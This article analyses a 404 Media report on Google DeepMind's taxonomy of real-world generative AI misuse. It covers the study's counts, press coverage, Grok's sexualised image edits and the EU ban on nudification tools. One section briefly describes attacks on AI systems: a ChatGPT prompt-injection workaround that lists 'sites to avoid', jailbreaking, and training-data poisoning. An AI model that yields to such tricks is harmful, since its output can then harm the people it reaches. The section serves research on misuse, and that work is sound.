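# Emanuel Maiberg on Google DeepMind's study of generative AI misuse

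## The article and the paper it reports

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video on request. A model that can illustrate a children's book can also fake a photograph of an explosion, and from 2023 on the press regularly reported on people who used such tools to deceive, defraud or humiliate others. Six researchers at Google collected these reports and sorted them by what people had done with the tools. Three worked at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory; two at Jigsaw, its think tank for online security; and one at Google.org, its charitable arm. In June 2024 they posted the result as a preprint, "Generative AI Misuse: A Taxonomy of Tactics and Insights from Real-World Data".

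About two weeks later, the journalist Emanuel Maiberg wrote about the paper for the technology news site 404 Media, under the headline "Google: AI Potentially Breaking Reality Is a Feature Not a Bug". Readers were sharing the article by 3 July 2024. Slashdot reposted the article's opening paragraphs as *Google Paper* on 5 July.

Maiberg is one of the four journalists who founded 404 Media in August 2023 and own it. All four came from Motherboard, Vice's technology section, which they left after Vice's bankruptcy and sale, according to TheWrap. Some of the news stories in the Google dataset were 404 Media's own, and a few more came from Motherboard, so Maiberg was reviewing a study based partly on his and his colleagues' reporting.

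### What Maiberg argued

Maiberg draws three claims from the paper. First, he argues that the harm comes mostly from people who use generative AI as its makers intended, often without breaking any of the tools' rules. This is the "feature" in his headline. Second, he argues that the researchers' method undercounts the harm because reporters can cover only a fraction of it. His main example is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real adult made or shared without that person's consent. Third, he reports that generative AI is "in many cases" already distorting what the public believes about politics and science.

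Maiberg contrasts the paper with warnings from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman about existential risk from future AI, which he calls "self-serving". He prefers the paper because it deals with harm that people are doing now. He also links it to his 404 Media article from that May, *Google Researchers Say AI Now Leading Disinformation Vector*, in which he made the same complaint about undercounting in a different Google study, which covered false images that fact checkers had caught.

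Finally, he criticizes the researchers for leaving out Google itself. The company builds and sells generative AI, and weeks earlier the AI answers in its search engine had become notorious for telling people to eat glue. This complaint is only half fair. The glue answer was a model's error, which the paper excludes by definition, and the researchers include Gemini and Bard, both Google products, among their search terms. But for remedies they call for collaboration between "policymakers, researchers, industry leaders, and civil society", which is too broad to give anyone, including their employer, a specific task. Google acknowledged Maiberg's request for comment but did not provide one in time for publication.

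### What counts as misuse

In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) define misuse as the deliberate use of generative AI, by a person or an organisation, to carry out or assist actions that may cause harm. The definition also covers attacks on generative AI systems. A chatbot making up a court case, or an image model drawing every doctor as a man, is not misuse unless someone deliberately exploits the fault.

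The word "may" makes the definition wide enough to include cases in which no harm occurred or was intended. In February 2024, two activist groups used generative AI to recreate the voices of people killed in school shootings, in recordings that pressed the US Congress to act on gun violence. The dataset includes that case, along with demonstrations by security researchers who probed a model's weaknesses to expose them. Marchal and colleagues deal with this by grouping the goals behind misuse. They class fraud and harassment as adversarial and research as benevolent. They place swaying opinion and making money in between, since people can pursue either without meaning harm.

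### How the researchers built the dataset

Earlier studies of generative AI misuse had mostly relied on forecasts and hypothetical scenarios. Public databases of AI incidents existed, but Marchal and colleagues considered them broad and focused mainly on risks and resulting harms. The researchers wanted to know what people actually did with the tools, step by step.

The researchers first reviewed academic and other literature on malicious uses to draw up an initial set of categories. They then looked for possible abuses with a proprietary "social listening" tool, which collects posts and articles from millions of sources, including X, Reddit, blogs and established news outlets. They also searched manually, pairing names of models and terms such as "deepfake" with words such as "harass", "victim" and "fake". After they removed duplicates and stories outside the definition, 191 cases remained,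 from reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. Maiberg writes that the incidents came from "the media and research papers", which is slightly inaccurate. The literature shaped the categories, but the cases all came from media reports, some of them about research.

Two of the authors independently read each report and noted which tactics it described. They revised the categories as new patterns emerged and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. The paper gives no figure for how often they disagreed, so readers cannot tell how likely another pair of coders would be to reach the same counts. When a report included enough information, they also recorded who was behind the misuse, whom it targeted and what its purpose was. The purpose is the least certain of these entries, since the researchers call it an "educated guess" from the context in the news story. Although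 a case can serve several goals, they recorded only the one they judged to be primary.

### Exploitation and compromise

Exploitation, one of the taxonomy's two branches, is misuse that relies on what a tool is built to do. *Mapping the misuse of generative AI* (Marchal and Xu, 2024), DeepMind's own summary of the paper, gives the example of an employee at an international company who joined a video meeting in February 2024 and made a transfer requested by what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a computer-generated fake, and the company reportedly lost HK$200 million, about US$26 million. The fraudsters did not have to defeat the software that made the faces and voices, because they used it for its ordinary function.

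Compromise is misuse that attacks the AI system itself, its safeguards or its training data. One case in the dataset was a workaround for ChatGPT, which would list problematic websites if the user asked for sites to avoid. The researchers classify this as prompt injection, which means manipulating a model's text instructions to get output the system is not supposed to give. Other forms of compromise include jailbreaking, which removes a model's restrictions altogether, and poisoning, which corrupts its training data.

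Exploitation covers ten tactics, six of which account for most of the dataset. The researchers distinguished the tactics that involve people by whether the output depicts a real or invented person, whether the depiction is fixed or acts in real time, and what the user does with it.

Impersonation means taking on a real person's identity and acting in that person's name. The paper's example is the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice in New Hampshire, apparently to keep voters at home. Appropriated likeness also uses a real person, but in a fixed image. In one case, someone altered photographs of Indian wrestlers whom police had detained at a protest so that the wrestlers appeared to be smiling. Sockpuppeting means inventing people and speaking through them, as when many fake accounts defended the United Arab Emirates' presidency of a climate summit. Non-consensual intimate imagery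 (NCII) could fit under any of these, depending on how it was made, but the researchers give it a separate category because of the damage it does and because platforms generally forbid it whatever its use.

Falsification concerns events, places, objects and documents rather than people. One example is the fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly unsettled the stock market. Scaling and amplification is the use of generative AI to automate the production and spread of content in large volumes. It often accompanies another tactic, since anyone running a network of invented personas needs content for them to post. The four smaller exploitation tactics are child sexual abuse material, infringement of intellectual property, counterfeiting, and the tailoring of content to particular targets.

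### The counts

The researchers' main table contains 249 tactic counts, each representing one tactic recorded in one case. There are more counts than cases because one case can involve several tactics. The table below regroups the counts. Its last column is recalculated and assumes that the coders recorded each tactic at most once per case.

| Tactic | Tactic counts | Share of 249 counts | Share of 191 cases |
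|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 55 | 22% | 29% |
| Scaling and amplification | 34 | 14% | 18% |
| Sockpuppeting | 31 | 12% | 16% |
| Falsification | 29 | 12% | 15% |
| NCII | 22 | 9% | 12% |
| Appropriated likeness | 20 | 8% | 10% |
| Four smaller exploitation tactics | 28 | 11% | |
| All compromise tactics | 30 | 12% | |

Exploitation makes up 219 of the 249 counts, or 88%, which the paper gives as "nearly 9 out of 10". Impersonation is by far the most common tactic, mostly through cloned voices and faked video. Together, impersonation, sockpuppeting, appropriated likeness and NCII make up 128 counts, or 51% of the total. The researchers call this group the manipulation of human likeness and put it at the centre of their findings. It includes more than deepfakes of real people, because sockpuppeting uses the faces of invented ones. Without sockpuppeting, the figure is 97 counts, or 39%.

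Of the 30 counts of compromise, 28 come from research and testing. Marchal and colleagues found only two real-world instances, and neither looks much like a criminal hack. One was a tool that lets artists invisibly alter their pictures to spoil them for any model trained on them without permission. The other was FreedomGPT, a chatbot that offered uncensored output. Exploitation accounts for 210 of the 212 counts that do not have research as their goal. However, the researchers warn that jailbreaks and similar attacks may be taking place without publicity.

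The most common goal is opinion manipulation, with 27% of the counts, followed by profit with 21% and fraud with 18%. Harassment accounts for 6%. About half the fraud counts involve impersonation, typically an advertisement in which a fake celebrity recommends an investment, or a call from a supposed relative in distress. Opinion manipulation also involves impersonation, but false images, invented personas and altered photographs are nearly as common. Many of these cases were emotionally charged pictures of war, unrest or urban decay, some of them from party staff during election campaigns. Much of the profit group is content farming, the mass production of cheap articles and books to sell or to surround with advertisements. Half of the 22 NCII counts also have profit as their goal, compared with eight for harassment, because people sell sexual deepfakes of celebrities or charge a fee to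 "undress" a photograph.

The paper wrongly calls these percentages shares of reported cases. For example, it gives falsification as 12%, which matches 29 out of 249 counts; as a share of the 191 cases, it would be 15%. The correction is easy for single tactics and raises their figures. Impersonation, for instance, occurs in 29% of cases, not 22%.

The published table can't be used to correct the shares for goals, because a case that combines three tactics adds three counts to its goal. The 66 counts under opinion manipulation could come from 66 separate cases (35% of the dataset) or from as few as 20 (about 10%). Neither extreme is likely. The average case has 1.3 tactics, and if that average held for every goal, the share would still be 27%. But campaigns to sway opinion often pair invented personas with mass posting, so the true share may be somewhat lower. The ranking of the three leading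 goals, which have 66, 51 and 45 counts, is therefore less secure than it looks.

The main finding still holds by a wide margin after the correction. Between 13 and 30 cases involved any compromise, so 84% to 93% of cases involved only exploitation.

The counts cannot show how much deception overall involves generative AI, because the dataset has no cases of ordinary photo editing or human-staffed content farms to compare against. Marchal and Xu acknowledge this in DeepMind's summary, and add that anecdotal evidence so far suggests that traditional methods are still more common.

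### How other outlets read the paper

Maiberg and Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times opened their articles on the paper with different points. Criddle began with a finding from the paper's counts, writing that deepfakes impersonating politicians and celebrities are far more prevalent than efforts to use AI in cyberattacks. Maiberg began with a warning about public understanding from the discussion section, where the researchers interpret those counts. A post on the blog Pixel Envy, *Report from Google Researchers Finds Impersonation Is the Most Likely Way*, set the two openings side by side.

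The researchers counted impersonation as a tactic 55 times and cyberattacks as a goal three times, which supports Criddle's comparison, though news reports are a poor source on covert hacking. She also reported that fakes of people were almost twice as common as the next most common misuse, which she said was falsifying information with text tools. That ratio fits impersonation and falsification, at 55 to 29, but sockpuppeting and "scaling and amplification" both rank between them in the researchers' table.

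Several outlets focused their headlines on politics. TechSpot tied the findings to the coming American election and repeated the 27% as a share of all reported cases, as the paper does. The Decoder's headline, *AI-powered opinion manipulation emerges as the biggest threat of generative models*, went further than the study, which measured how often the press reported each kind of misuse and did not rank the kinds by danger. A single transfer of HK$200 million counts about the same in the study's table as a doctored campaign picture.

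Other outlets opened less dramatically. Tech Policy Press presented the paper as filling a gap in research, and Discover emphasised the variety of the schemes. Pixel Envy focused more on Google. Its author cautioned that the paper was a preprint and noted that, within days of its submission on 19 June, the press reported that Google was building chatbots modelled on celebrities and YouTube personalities.

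Other outlets shared Maiberg's reading. MediaPost's *Google Researchers Warn AI Could Prompt 'Distrust' Of Information In Ads, Content* also put the damage to trust first. 80 Level's *Google's New Research Shows How Generative AI Harms the Internet* credited 404 Media with spotting the paper, but went further than Maiberg. He had written that people who flood the internet with fakes are using the tools as intended, while 80 Level wrote that the flood itself "is by design".

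## The claim that the harm is "a feature, not a bug"

Maiberg's headline calls the harm from generative AI a feature, something the maker put there on purpose, rather than a bug, a fault the maker wants to remove. He reasons that most people who misuse the tools do not hack them, and that much of what they do breaks none of the tools' rules. The harm therefore comes from the product as designed, and the company behind the product shares responsibility for it. Maiberg mostly implies the point about responsibility, by complaining that the paper omits Google and by mentioning a "venture capital-backed industry" that made it easy to flood the internet. The headline also credits the idea to Google, although the phrase is Maiberg's and the researchers do not use it.

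### Maiberg's examples

In his 404 Media article, Maiberg gives three examples. ElevenLabs sells a voice-cloning tool, and he writes that nothing prevents a user from cloning a coworker's voice. Civitai, a website where people share image models, has a policy against nonconsensual intimate imagery, but a user can download a model of a particular celebrity and another that is good at generating pornography, then run both on a home computer with free software. The third example is the mass of AI-generated images on Facebook, which his colleague Jason Koebler had been covering. Maiberg writes that the people who post them may sometimes break Facebook's rules but do not break the image generators' rules.

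Only the Facebook example is about conduct that the tool's rules allow. Civitai has a rule but cannot enforce it once the files are on someone else's machine. Maiberg's point about ElevenLabs is that no technical barrier stops the user, which leaves open what the company's terms forbid. One news story in the Google dataset reported that an AI voice company had clamped down after users of the forum 4chan cloned celebrities' voices for abuse, so at least one such company did object to this use.

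Maiberg's claim that most misusers do not hack the tools is the paper's own main finding, with exploitation making up 88% of tactic counts. Saying that these people are "using them as intended" goes further, because those counts include 22 of NCII and nine of child sexual abuse material, which developers generally forbid. Marchal and colleagues' account of NCII is closer to "bug" than to "feature", since they describe it as partly a technical problem, made worse by vulnerabilities that developers are trying to fix by cleaning training data and blocking prompts.

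### The "vast majority"

Maiberg says the paper's most interesting observation is that "the vast majority of these harms" are often neither overtly malicious nor against the tools' rules. He combines the nine-in-ten figure for exploitation with a separate finding. The researchers describe only what they call "new, lower-level forms of misuse" as often "neither overtly malicious" nor a breach of the rules. Their examples are generating and reusing content at scale and personalised political messages, such as a candidate's cloned voice greeting voters in languages the candidate does not speak. They also mention recreating the voices of the dead for a cause, which they say does not necessarily violate a model's content policies.

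The video-call fraud shows why the two findings should be kept separate. It is among the nine in ten cases, but the fraudsters' purpose was plainly malicious.

Marchal and colleagues never count the lower-level forms, but their tables allow a rough upper limit. Five of the goals they class as "not inherently adversarial" appear in the counts: opinion manipulation (66), profit (51), reach (9), parody (4) and subversion (2). These total 132 of the 249 tactic counts. Twelve of the 132 are non-consensual intimate imagery and two are child sexual abuse material. Tool policies generally forbid both, so excluding them leaves a rough upper limit of 118.

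| Tactic counts included | Number | Share of all 249 | Share of the 212 without research |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goals "not inherently adversarial" | 132 | 53% | 62% |
| The same, without NCII and child sexual abuse material | 118 | 47% | 56% |
| Of these, only mass production and tailoring of content | 23 | 9% | 11% |

The figure of 118 is almost certainly too high. It still includes 20 counts of impersonation aimed at swaying opinion, among them the fake Biden robocalls. A state propaganda campaign also counts toward it, because its goal is opinion manipulation. So do the two subversion cases, which are attacks on AI systems rather than ordinary use. The figure may also leave out some counts that belong in it, since the coders could not determine the goal behind six. Adding all six would raise the share without research to 58%.

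The bottom row of the table uses a much narrower reading, counting only the two tactics closest to the researchers' own examples, scaling and amplification (21 counts) and targeting (2). That is probably too strict, because a flattering fake photograph of a candidate would fall under another tactic. The true share lies somewhere between the two readings, and the data don't show where. Even the upper end of that range is only a little over half, which is not a vast majority.

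### Rules that nobody enforces

Maiberg has a good reply to this, which is that a rule nobody enforces does not change what the tool does. Civitai's policy against NCII does not affect someone who has already downloaded the files, and terms of service do not stop anyone from cloning a coworker's voice. The researchers did not record how many of the 249 counts the tool would have refused to carry out, which on this view matters far more than how many broke a rule.

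The reply works, but it requires Maiberg to drop the claim that most misuse is within the rules and argue instead that the rules are weak. That may well be the better argument, because a company that forbids a use has shown that it foresaw it. If the company then doesn't enforce the rule, it will find it harder to claim that the misuse was a surprise.

Blame also depends on who can act. ElevenLabs runs its service on its own systems, so it can check whose voice a customer uploads. Civitai loses control of a model once someone downloads it, though it still chooses which models to host. The maker of an image generator has the weakest connection to the harm in the case of the flood of pictures on Facebook, because a single picture may be harmless and the trouble comes from the volume and from Facebook's decision to show the pictures to people. "The product as designed" covers all three cases,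 but the makers are not equally to blame.

Another, older objection is that a toolmaker is not to blame for what customers do with a general-purpose tool. Image editors could fake photographs long before generative AI, and Marchal and Xu point out that impersonation and invented personas are older than the technology. They think the difference is that people without technical skill can now do what used to require it. That weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because the same ease of use makes the tools useful to everyone else.

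### What the researchers ask of developers

The vague call for collaboration that Maiberg criticizes comes from the paper's conclusion. In the more pointed discussion section, Marchal and colleagues write that many common forms of misuse depend on capabilities that developers are "actively working to enhance", such as photorealistic output. They call watermarks and detectors promising but "far from panaceas". They add that restrictions on specific capabilities "may be warranted" where the risk of misuse is high and other measures are not enough.

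Six Google employees wrote this, and it comes close to Maiberg's own argument. But they don't name a company or a capability, or say how high the risk would have to be. For scams and other deception, they put more weight on preparing the public, mainly through "prebunking", or showing people a manipulative technique before they encounter it. Jigsaw makes prebunking videos. The advice has some value, since a forewarned employee might have telephoned head office before transferring HK$200 million, but it doesn't help a woman when someone has turned her photograph into a fake nude.

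### Google's safeguards and their record

Google gave a fuller answer in August 2024, a month after Maiberg's article, in a summary of the paper on DeepMind's website, where Marchal and Xu list several measures. YouTube had begun to require creators to disclose realistic content they had altered or generated, and Google's advertising policy required the same of election advertisers. Google had joined the steering committee of C2PA, an industry coalition whose standard attaches a tamper-resistant record of how a file was made. It was also adding SynthID, its watermarking tool, to more products and working on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

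Apart from the red-teaming, these measures are meant to show people where content came from. None of them withdraws a capability. The YouTube rule also relied on uploaders to report themselves, and people who mean to deceive have little reason to do that.

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, has tested how well the labels work. One of its founders, Alexios Mantzarlis, gave the Google researchers feedback on their paper. In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third.

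The second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator reported that YouTube labelled roughly half of what it received. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Google's tools attached C2PA data more consistently than they had in October.

In a later briefing, Indicator added that YouTube had failed to label half of the videos made with Veo, Google's own video generator. These should have been the easiest videos to label, because Google owned the generator and the platform, had written the labelling policy, and needed no other company's cooperation.

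In May 2026, YouTube began to detect and label realistic AI content automatically, and it moved the labels from the description to on or directly below the video. Creators can dispute a label, but The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* reports that labels on videos made with Veo and YouTube's other AI tools are permanent. These changes fix the weakest part of the 2024 policy, which was its dependence on honest uploaders.

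Labels on AI content sometimes expose fraud. The same Indicator briefing describes a Lyft driver in Florida who charged two teenagers for spilling food on the back seat and sent a photograph as proof. One of the teenagers noticed the watermark of Gemini, Google's AI model, in the corner. Lyft offered to refund the charge and removed the driver. But a label can help only when someone is being deceived, and sexual images of a real person humiliate that person whether or not viewers know the images are fake.

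### Grok's editing button

The closest match to Maiberg's headline came about eighteen months after his article, from a different company. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X introduced an "edit image" button that let users alter pictures on the platform with Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Fatimah (2026) reports in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that complaints soon poured in. Users needed no technical skill or clever prompt. According to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, they could take a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or remove her clothes.

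The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. The estimate needs some care because the Center used an AI tool to classify the sample and counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the Center also did not look at the prompts, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures of invented ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives a lower figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, which is still very large for a function that had only just appeared.

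A message from Grok's account on X attributed the images to "lapses in safeguards", which implies a bug. But the button was a deliberate product launch. On 9 January xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users, which Engadget said "merely turned it into a premium feature". Five days later X restricted the undressing of real people. X and xAI were evidently able to limit the function within about three weeks of launching it, so offering it without those limits was a choice.

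The Grok case therefore strongly supports the view that a maker can share responsibility for ordinary use of its product. But it doesn't support the claim that most harmful use is within the rules, because the makers treated these images as a failure of their safeguards. Regulators also looked beyond the individual users. The European Commission, two British regulators and Ireland's data protection authority each opened formal investigations over sexualised AI images such as Grok's, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

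### The EU ban on nudification tools

The European Union then wrote the maker's responsibility into law. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act left the Act's short list of banned practices unchanged. In March 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a ban on "nudifier" apps, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* recounts. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) connects the ban to the outrage over Grok. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

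The ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A company may not put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to make such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation's suggested safeguards include cleaner training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and ways to report abuse. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material.

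The test of foreseeability is close to a legal version of Maiberg's argument. A company can no longer defend itself by saying that its image editor was meant for something else. In *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, Kitson (2026) quotes Michael McNamara, who helped to lead the European Parliament's work on the ban. He said that under earlier law victims had to seek a remedy after they found an image, whereas "now we are stopping it at source".

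The ban is narrow, though. In the Google dataset, NCII and child sexual abuse material make up 31 of the 249 tactic counts, or 12%. They are also the uses that tool policies already forbade, so the EU has accepted that the maker is responsible in the cases where Maiberg's point about unbroken rules does not hold. The ban does not cover a coworker's cloned voice unless the recording is sexual, and it does not cover most of the flood of pictures on Facebook.

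Even some of the Grok images would probably fall outside the European Union's text, which excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. That exclusion seems to cover most edits that put a woman in a bikini. Civitai is a harder case because the foreseeability test applies only when a system can produce the material "without requiring significant technical modification", in the wording reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It is unclear whether combining two downloaded models counts as a significant modification. The AI Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so someone making such images at home is a matter for the criminal law.

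The EU relies on marking for other synthetic content, as Google does, but makes it compulsory. Since 2 December, systems that were on the market before August have also had to mark AI output in a machine-readable way. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a large company risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for unmarked output, and up to €35 million or 7% for breaking the nudification ban, in each case whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so the fine for a small nudification site could be modest.

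The digital-rights network EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban through and bypassed the review procedure the AI Act already provided. This objection concerns process and leaves open whether makers should answer for foreseeable misuse.

Enforcement is the more immediate difficulty. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Commission has meanwhile demanded that Apple, Google and Meta explain how they keep nudification apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Benton's Euronews report, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026).

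## The claim that the paper undercounts the harm

In his 404 Media article, Maiberg complains that press reports capture only a fraction of the harm. He grants that research based on them is "directionally likely to be accurate", but says it "does not come close to capturing the scale of what is actually happening".

Maiberg is right about scale, and Marchal and colleagues do not claim otherwise, since they never estimate how much misuse there is in the world. But they rank the kinds of misuse, and they apply the ranking to "real-world cases" as well as to press coverage. With undercounting, the ranking is reliable only if the press misses every kind at about the same rate. If the press covers one fraud in a hundred but one fake nude in ten thousand, each kind's share of the total is wrong too.

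This makes Maiberg's concession awkward, because he also argues that the press underreports NCII in particular. If the true number of NCII cases, relative to everything else, were three times the paper's published count, at 66 instead of 22, NCII would overtake impersonation (55) as the most common tactic. If the extra cases had the same mix of goals as the recorded ones, profit would also overtake opinion manipulation as the most common goal, by 73 to 68. The broader finding that people mostly misuse human likeness would get stronger.

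### One seller and 53,190 images

Maiberg's main evidence is a seller he had recently exposed on Patreon, a website where fans pay creators by subscription. By the time Maiberg asked Patreon for comment, this one person had made 53,190 non-consensual images of celebrities. 404 Media's *How Makers of Nonconsensual AI Porn Make a Living on Patreon* describes how the seller, who went by "aesthetic illusions", kept a harmless-looking page on Patreon and advertised the real product on Telegram. The seller had resigned from their day job, according to an email they sent subscribers on 13 May 2024. Patreon removed the page and two others like it after Maiberg's inquiry.

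The Google dataset stops in March 2024, so it could not have included this story. If it had, the seller would have been one case out of 192. The press reported the AI-generated nudes of Taylor Swift that went viral in January 2024 as a single event, but Maiberg adds that the Telegram and 4chan communities that first shared them were already active and have posted new NCII every day since.

However, the example is weaker evidence about NCII than it seems, because counting cases hides the volume of anything that software can mass-produce. A content farm that publishes thousands of articles also counts as one case, as does a network of invented personas. The 53,190 figure also isn't the number of victims, since a seller can make hundreds of images of the same actress.

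Still, this seller was not an isolated case. The Daily Dot reported that security researcher Jeremiah Fowler had found an unsecured database with 93,485 images from a single "nudify" app, and that nearly all the images he looked at were explicit. According to the summaries on 404 Media's *Emanuel Maiberg* page, Civitai hosted more than 50,000 models designed to recreate the likenesses of real people. After Civitai banned models used for non-consensual sexual images, users reuploaded 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face.

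Maiberg's other reason is specific to NCII. He says that porn is still taboo and that publications hesitate to cover it. The researchers' search may have added to the undercount. Their published keywords include "victim", "abuse" and "fake" but no sexual terms, and neither Civitai nor any nudification app is on the list. Searching for "deepfake" together with "abuse" would have caught many of these stories anyway, so the effect was probably modest.

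### What the researchers think the press misses

Marchal and colleagues also expect the press to be biased, but in a different direction. They think it favours sensational incidents and those that directly affect what people see and hear. It would then miss covert or technical misuse, such as using generative AI to disguise malicious code to get it past security filters. Companies may also keep such attacks private. The researchers acknowledge that fakes of people may rank first in their table partly because such fakes attract coverage. They propose pooling anonymised incident data, as the aviation industry does to share safety information.

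The researchers' view seems to imply that the press overreports NCII, since a fake nude of a pop star makes a sensational story. That view and the claim that the paper undercounts the harm can both be true if reporters mostly cover famous victims. They may write at length about Taylor Swift and never hear about a teenager whose classmates pass around a fake nude of her. Press data would then exaggerate the share of celebrities among the victims and still miss most of the victims.

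Maiberg also says that the paper's main finding "lines up with the reporting we've done at 404 Media". This is weaker support than it sounds, because the dataset includes some of that reporting. The overlap has little direct effect, since even 20 such stories would be only about a tenth of the 191 cases. The larger problem is that the paper and Maiberg both depend on what journalists can find and confirm, so testing either view of the press requires evidence from other sources.

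### Maiberg's article on false images

Maiberg had made the undercounting argument before, in a May 2024 article for 404 Media about false images. That article covered *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a study by a team from Google and several fact-checking organisations. *AMMEBA* used 135,838 English-language fact checks. For each false claim, 83 trained raters recorded what kind of media it relied on and how someone had manipulated that media. According to Maiberg, the researchers found that "most image-based disinformation is now AI-generated".

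The most common technique was context manipulation, in which someone presents a picture, often a genuine one, with a false claim about what it shows. For example, a photograph of a hotel in Singapore circulated as a hotel in Kenya. Dufour and colleagues write that context manipulations were still the majority when data collection ended in November 2023. AI-generated images had risen fast that year as a share of all the images in the study, but they belonged to a separate, smaller group of pictures whose content someone had altered or invented. Even within that group, they were only "nearly as common" as two older types, ordinary photo edits and altered text.

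These statements give a rough upper limit for the share of AI images. If context manipulations made up more than half of the manipulated images, altered and invented pictures made up less than half. AI images were less common than either of the two older types, so they were under a third of that group and below about a sixth of the total, assuming that the categories overlap little. Maiberg may have misread a chart that covers only altered and invented pictures, where the rise of AI looks dramatic. The researchers say that this may have changed after November 2023.

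His complaint about undercounting is better founded. Producing AI disinformation is much easier than fact-checking it, a point made in the article's subheading. The raters also had to rely on the fact checks, so they recorded an image as AI-generated only if the fact checker had identified it as such. Dufour and colleagues noticed several images that had the hallmarks of AI but that the fact checkers had not flagged.

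But attention can also push the apparent share of AI fakes up. Dufour and colleagues measured this attention with a "Hype Index", the average number of fact checks per image for each type of manipulation. The index for AI images rose sharply in early 2023, around the time a fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, then fell to about the level for ordinary photo edits. The researchers removed duplicates before they calculated shares, so ten fact checks of the same picture counted as one image. They could not remove the effect of attention on which images fact checkers chose to check, and they attribute the rise of AI images partly to a change in what fact checkers were looking for.

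A count of AI-generated false images can be too low while AI's share of all false images is overstated. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 false images are AI-generated. Fact checkers are fascinated by AI, so they check 20% of the AI images but only 5% of the other 900. That gives them 20 AI images and 45 others. They have missed four-fifths of the AI images, yet AI appears to account for 31% of false images when the real figure is 10%.

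Because every case in the misuse paper involves AI, only attention to particular uses of AI, rather than to AI in general, can distort its shares in this way. Election deepfakes were a popular subject in 2023 and early 2024, and opinion manipulation is the most common goal in the dataset.

### What people report on Reddit

Social media offers a partial check, because people can describe what happened to them without waiting for a reporter. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) draws on 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Most of the researchers work at Google, and the lead author did the research there as a student. The team used a language model to pick out about 575,000 posts about harm from AI and sort them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.

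The category for misleading content and deception contains 45,170 posts. Its largest subcategory, deepfake and synthetic media abuse, contains 14,929, and Rowe and colleagues say these mainly concern non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Some of the people who wrote these posts were targets themselves. One described a harassment campaign in which men used an AI tool to edit her old pictures and posted the results in her replies.

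The balance between the kinds of misuse is very different from the one in the press dataset:

| Kind of misuse | Tactic counts in the press dataset | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion manipulation (on Reddit, political disinformation) | 66 | 2,087 |
| Fraud and scams | 45 | 16,076 |
| NCII (on Reddit, all deepfake abuse) | 22 | 14,929 |

In the press dataset, opinion manipulation is counted three times as often as NCII, while on Reddit, deepfake abuse has about seven times as many posts as political disinformation. This is good evidence for Maiberg's view that NCII is more widespread than press coverage indicates, and it also suggests that the press overweights politics.

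The comparison is rough, however, because the categories do not match exactly and the Reddit period includes the Grok episode, which must have produced many posts in a short time. Reddit also has its own bias towards harms that victims notice. In more than 70% of the posts, the writer was the person harmed, so the data can include a woman who was sent a fake nude of herself but not a voter who doesn't know that a fake video fooled him. Rowe and colleagues accept that harms to society as a whole are hard to see in their data.

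Counting posts is also different from counting incidents, because many people can write about the same event, and some of the deepfake posts came from people worried about their own use of pornography. The language model's filter was deliberately loose, and when the researchers checked a sample of the posts it had kept, about three in ten did not belong. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, while the targets of NCII are mostly women, so the posts may still understate the amount of NCII.

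### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents are much larger than the Google dataset, but they also depend on press reports. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, 1,143 of which came from an OECD monitor that gathers news reports. They found that harm was associated more often with misuse, poor oversight and the setting of use than with defects in the model itself.

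That fits the Google paper's account of people exploiting tools that work as designed. One of its examples is from Almendralejo in Spain, where school students used a commercial app to make fake nudes of their female classmates from ordinary photographs. The case counts as one incident, however many girls were in the pictures. Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about causes as provisional because their coders agreed only moderately on what went wrong in each case.

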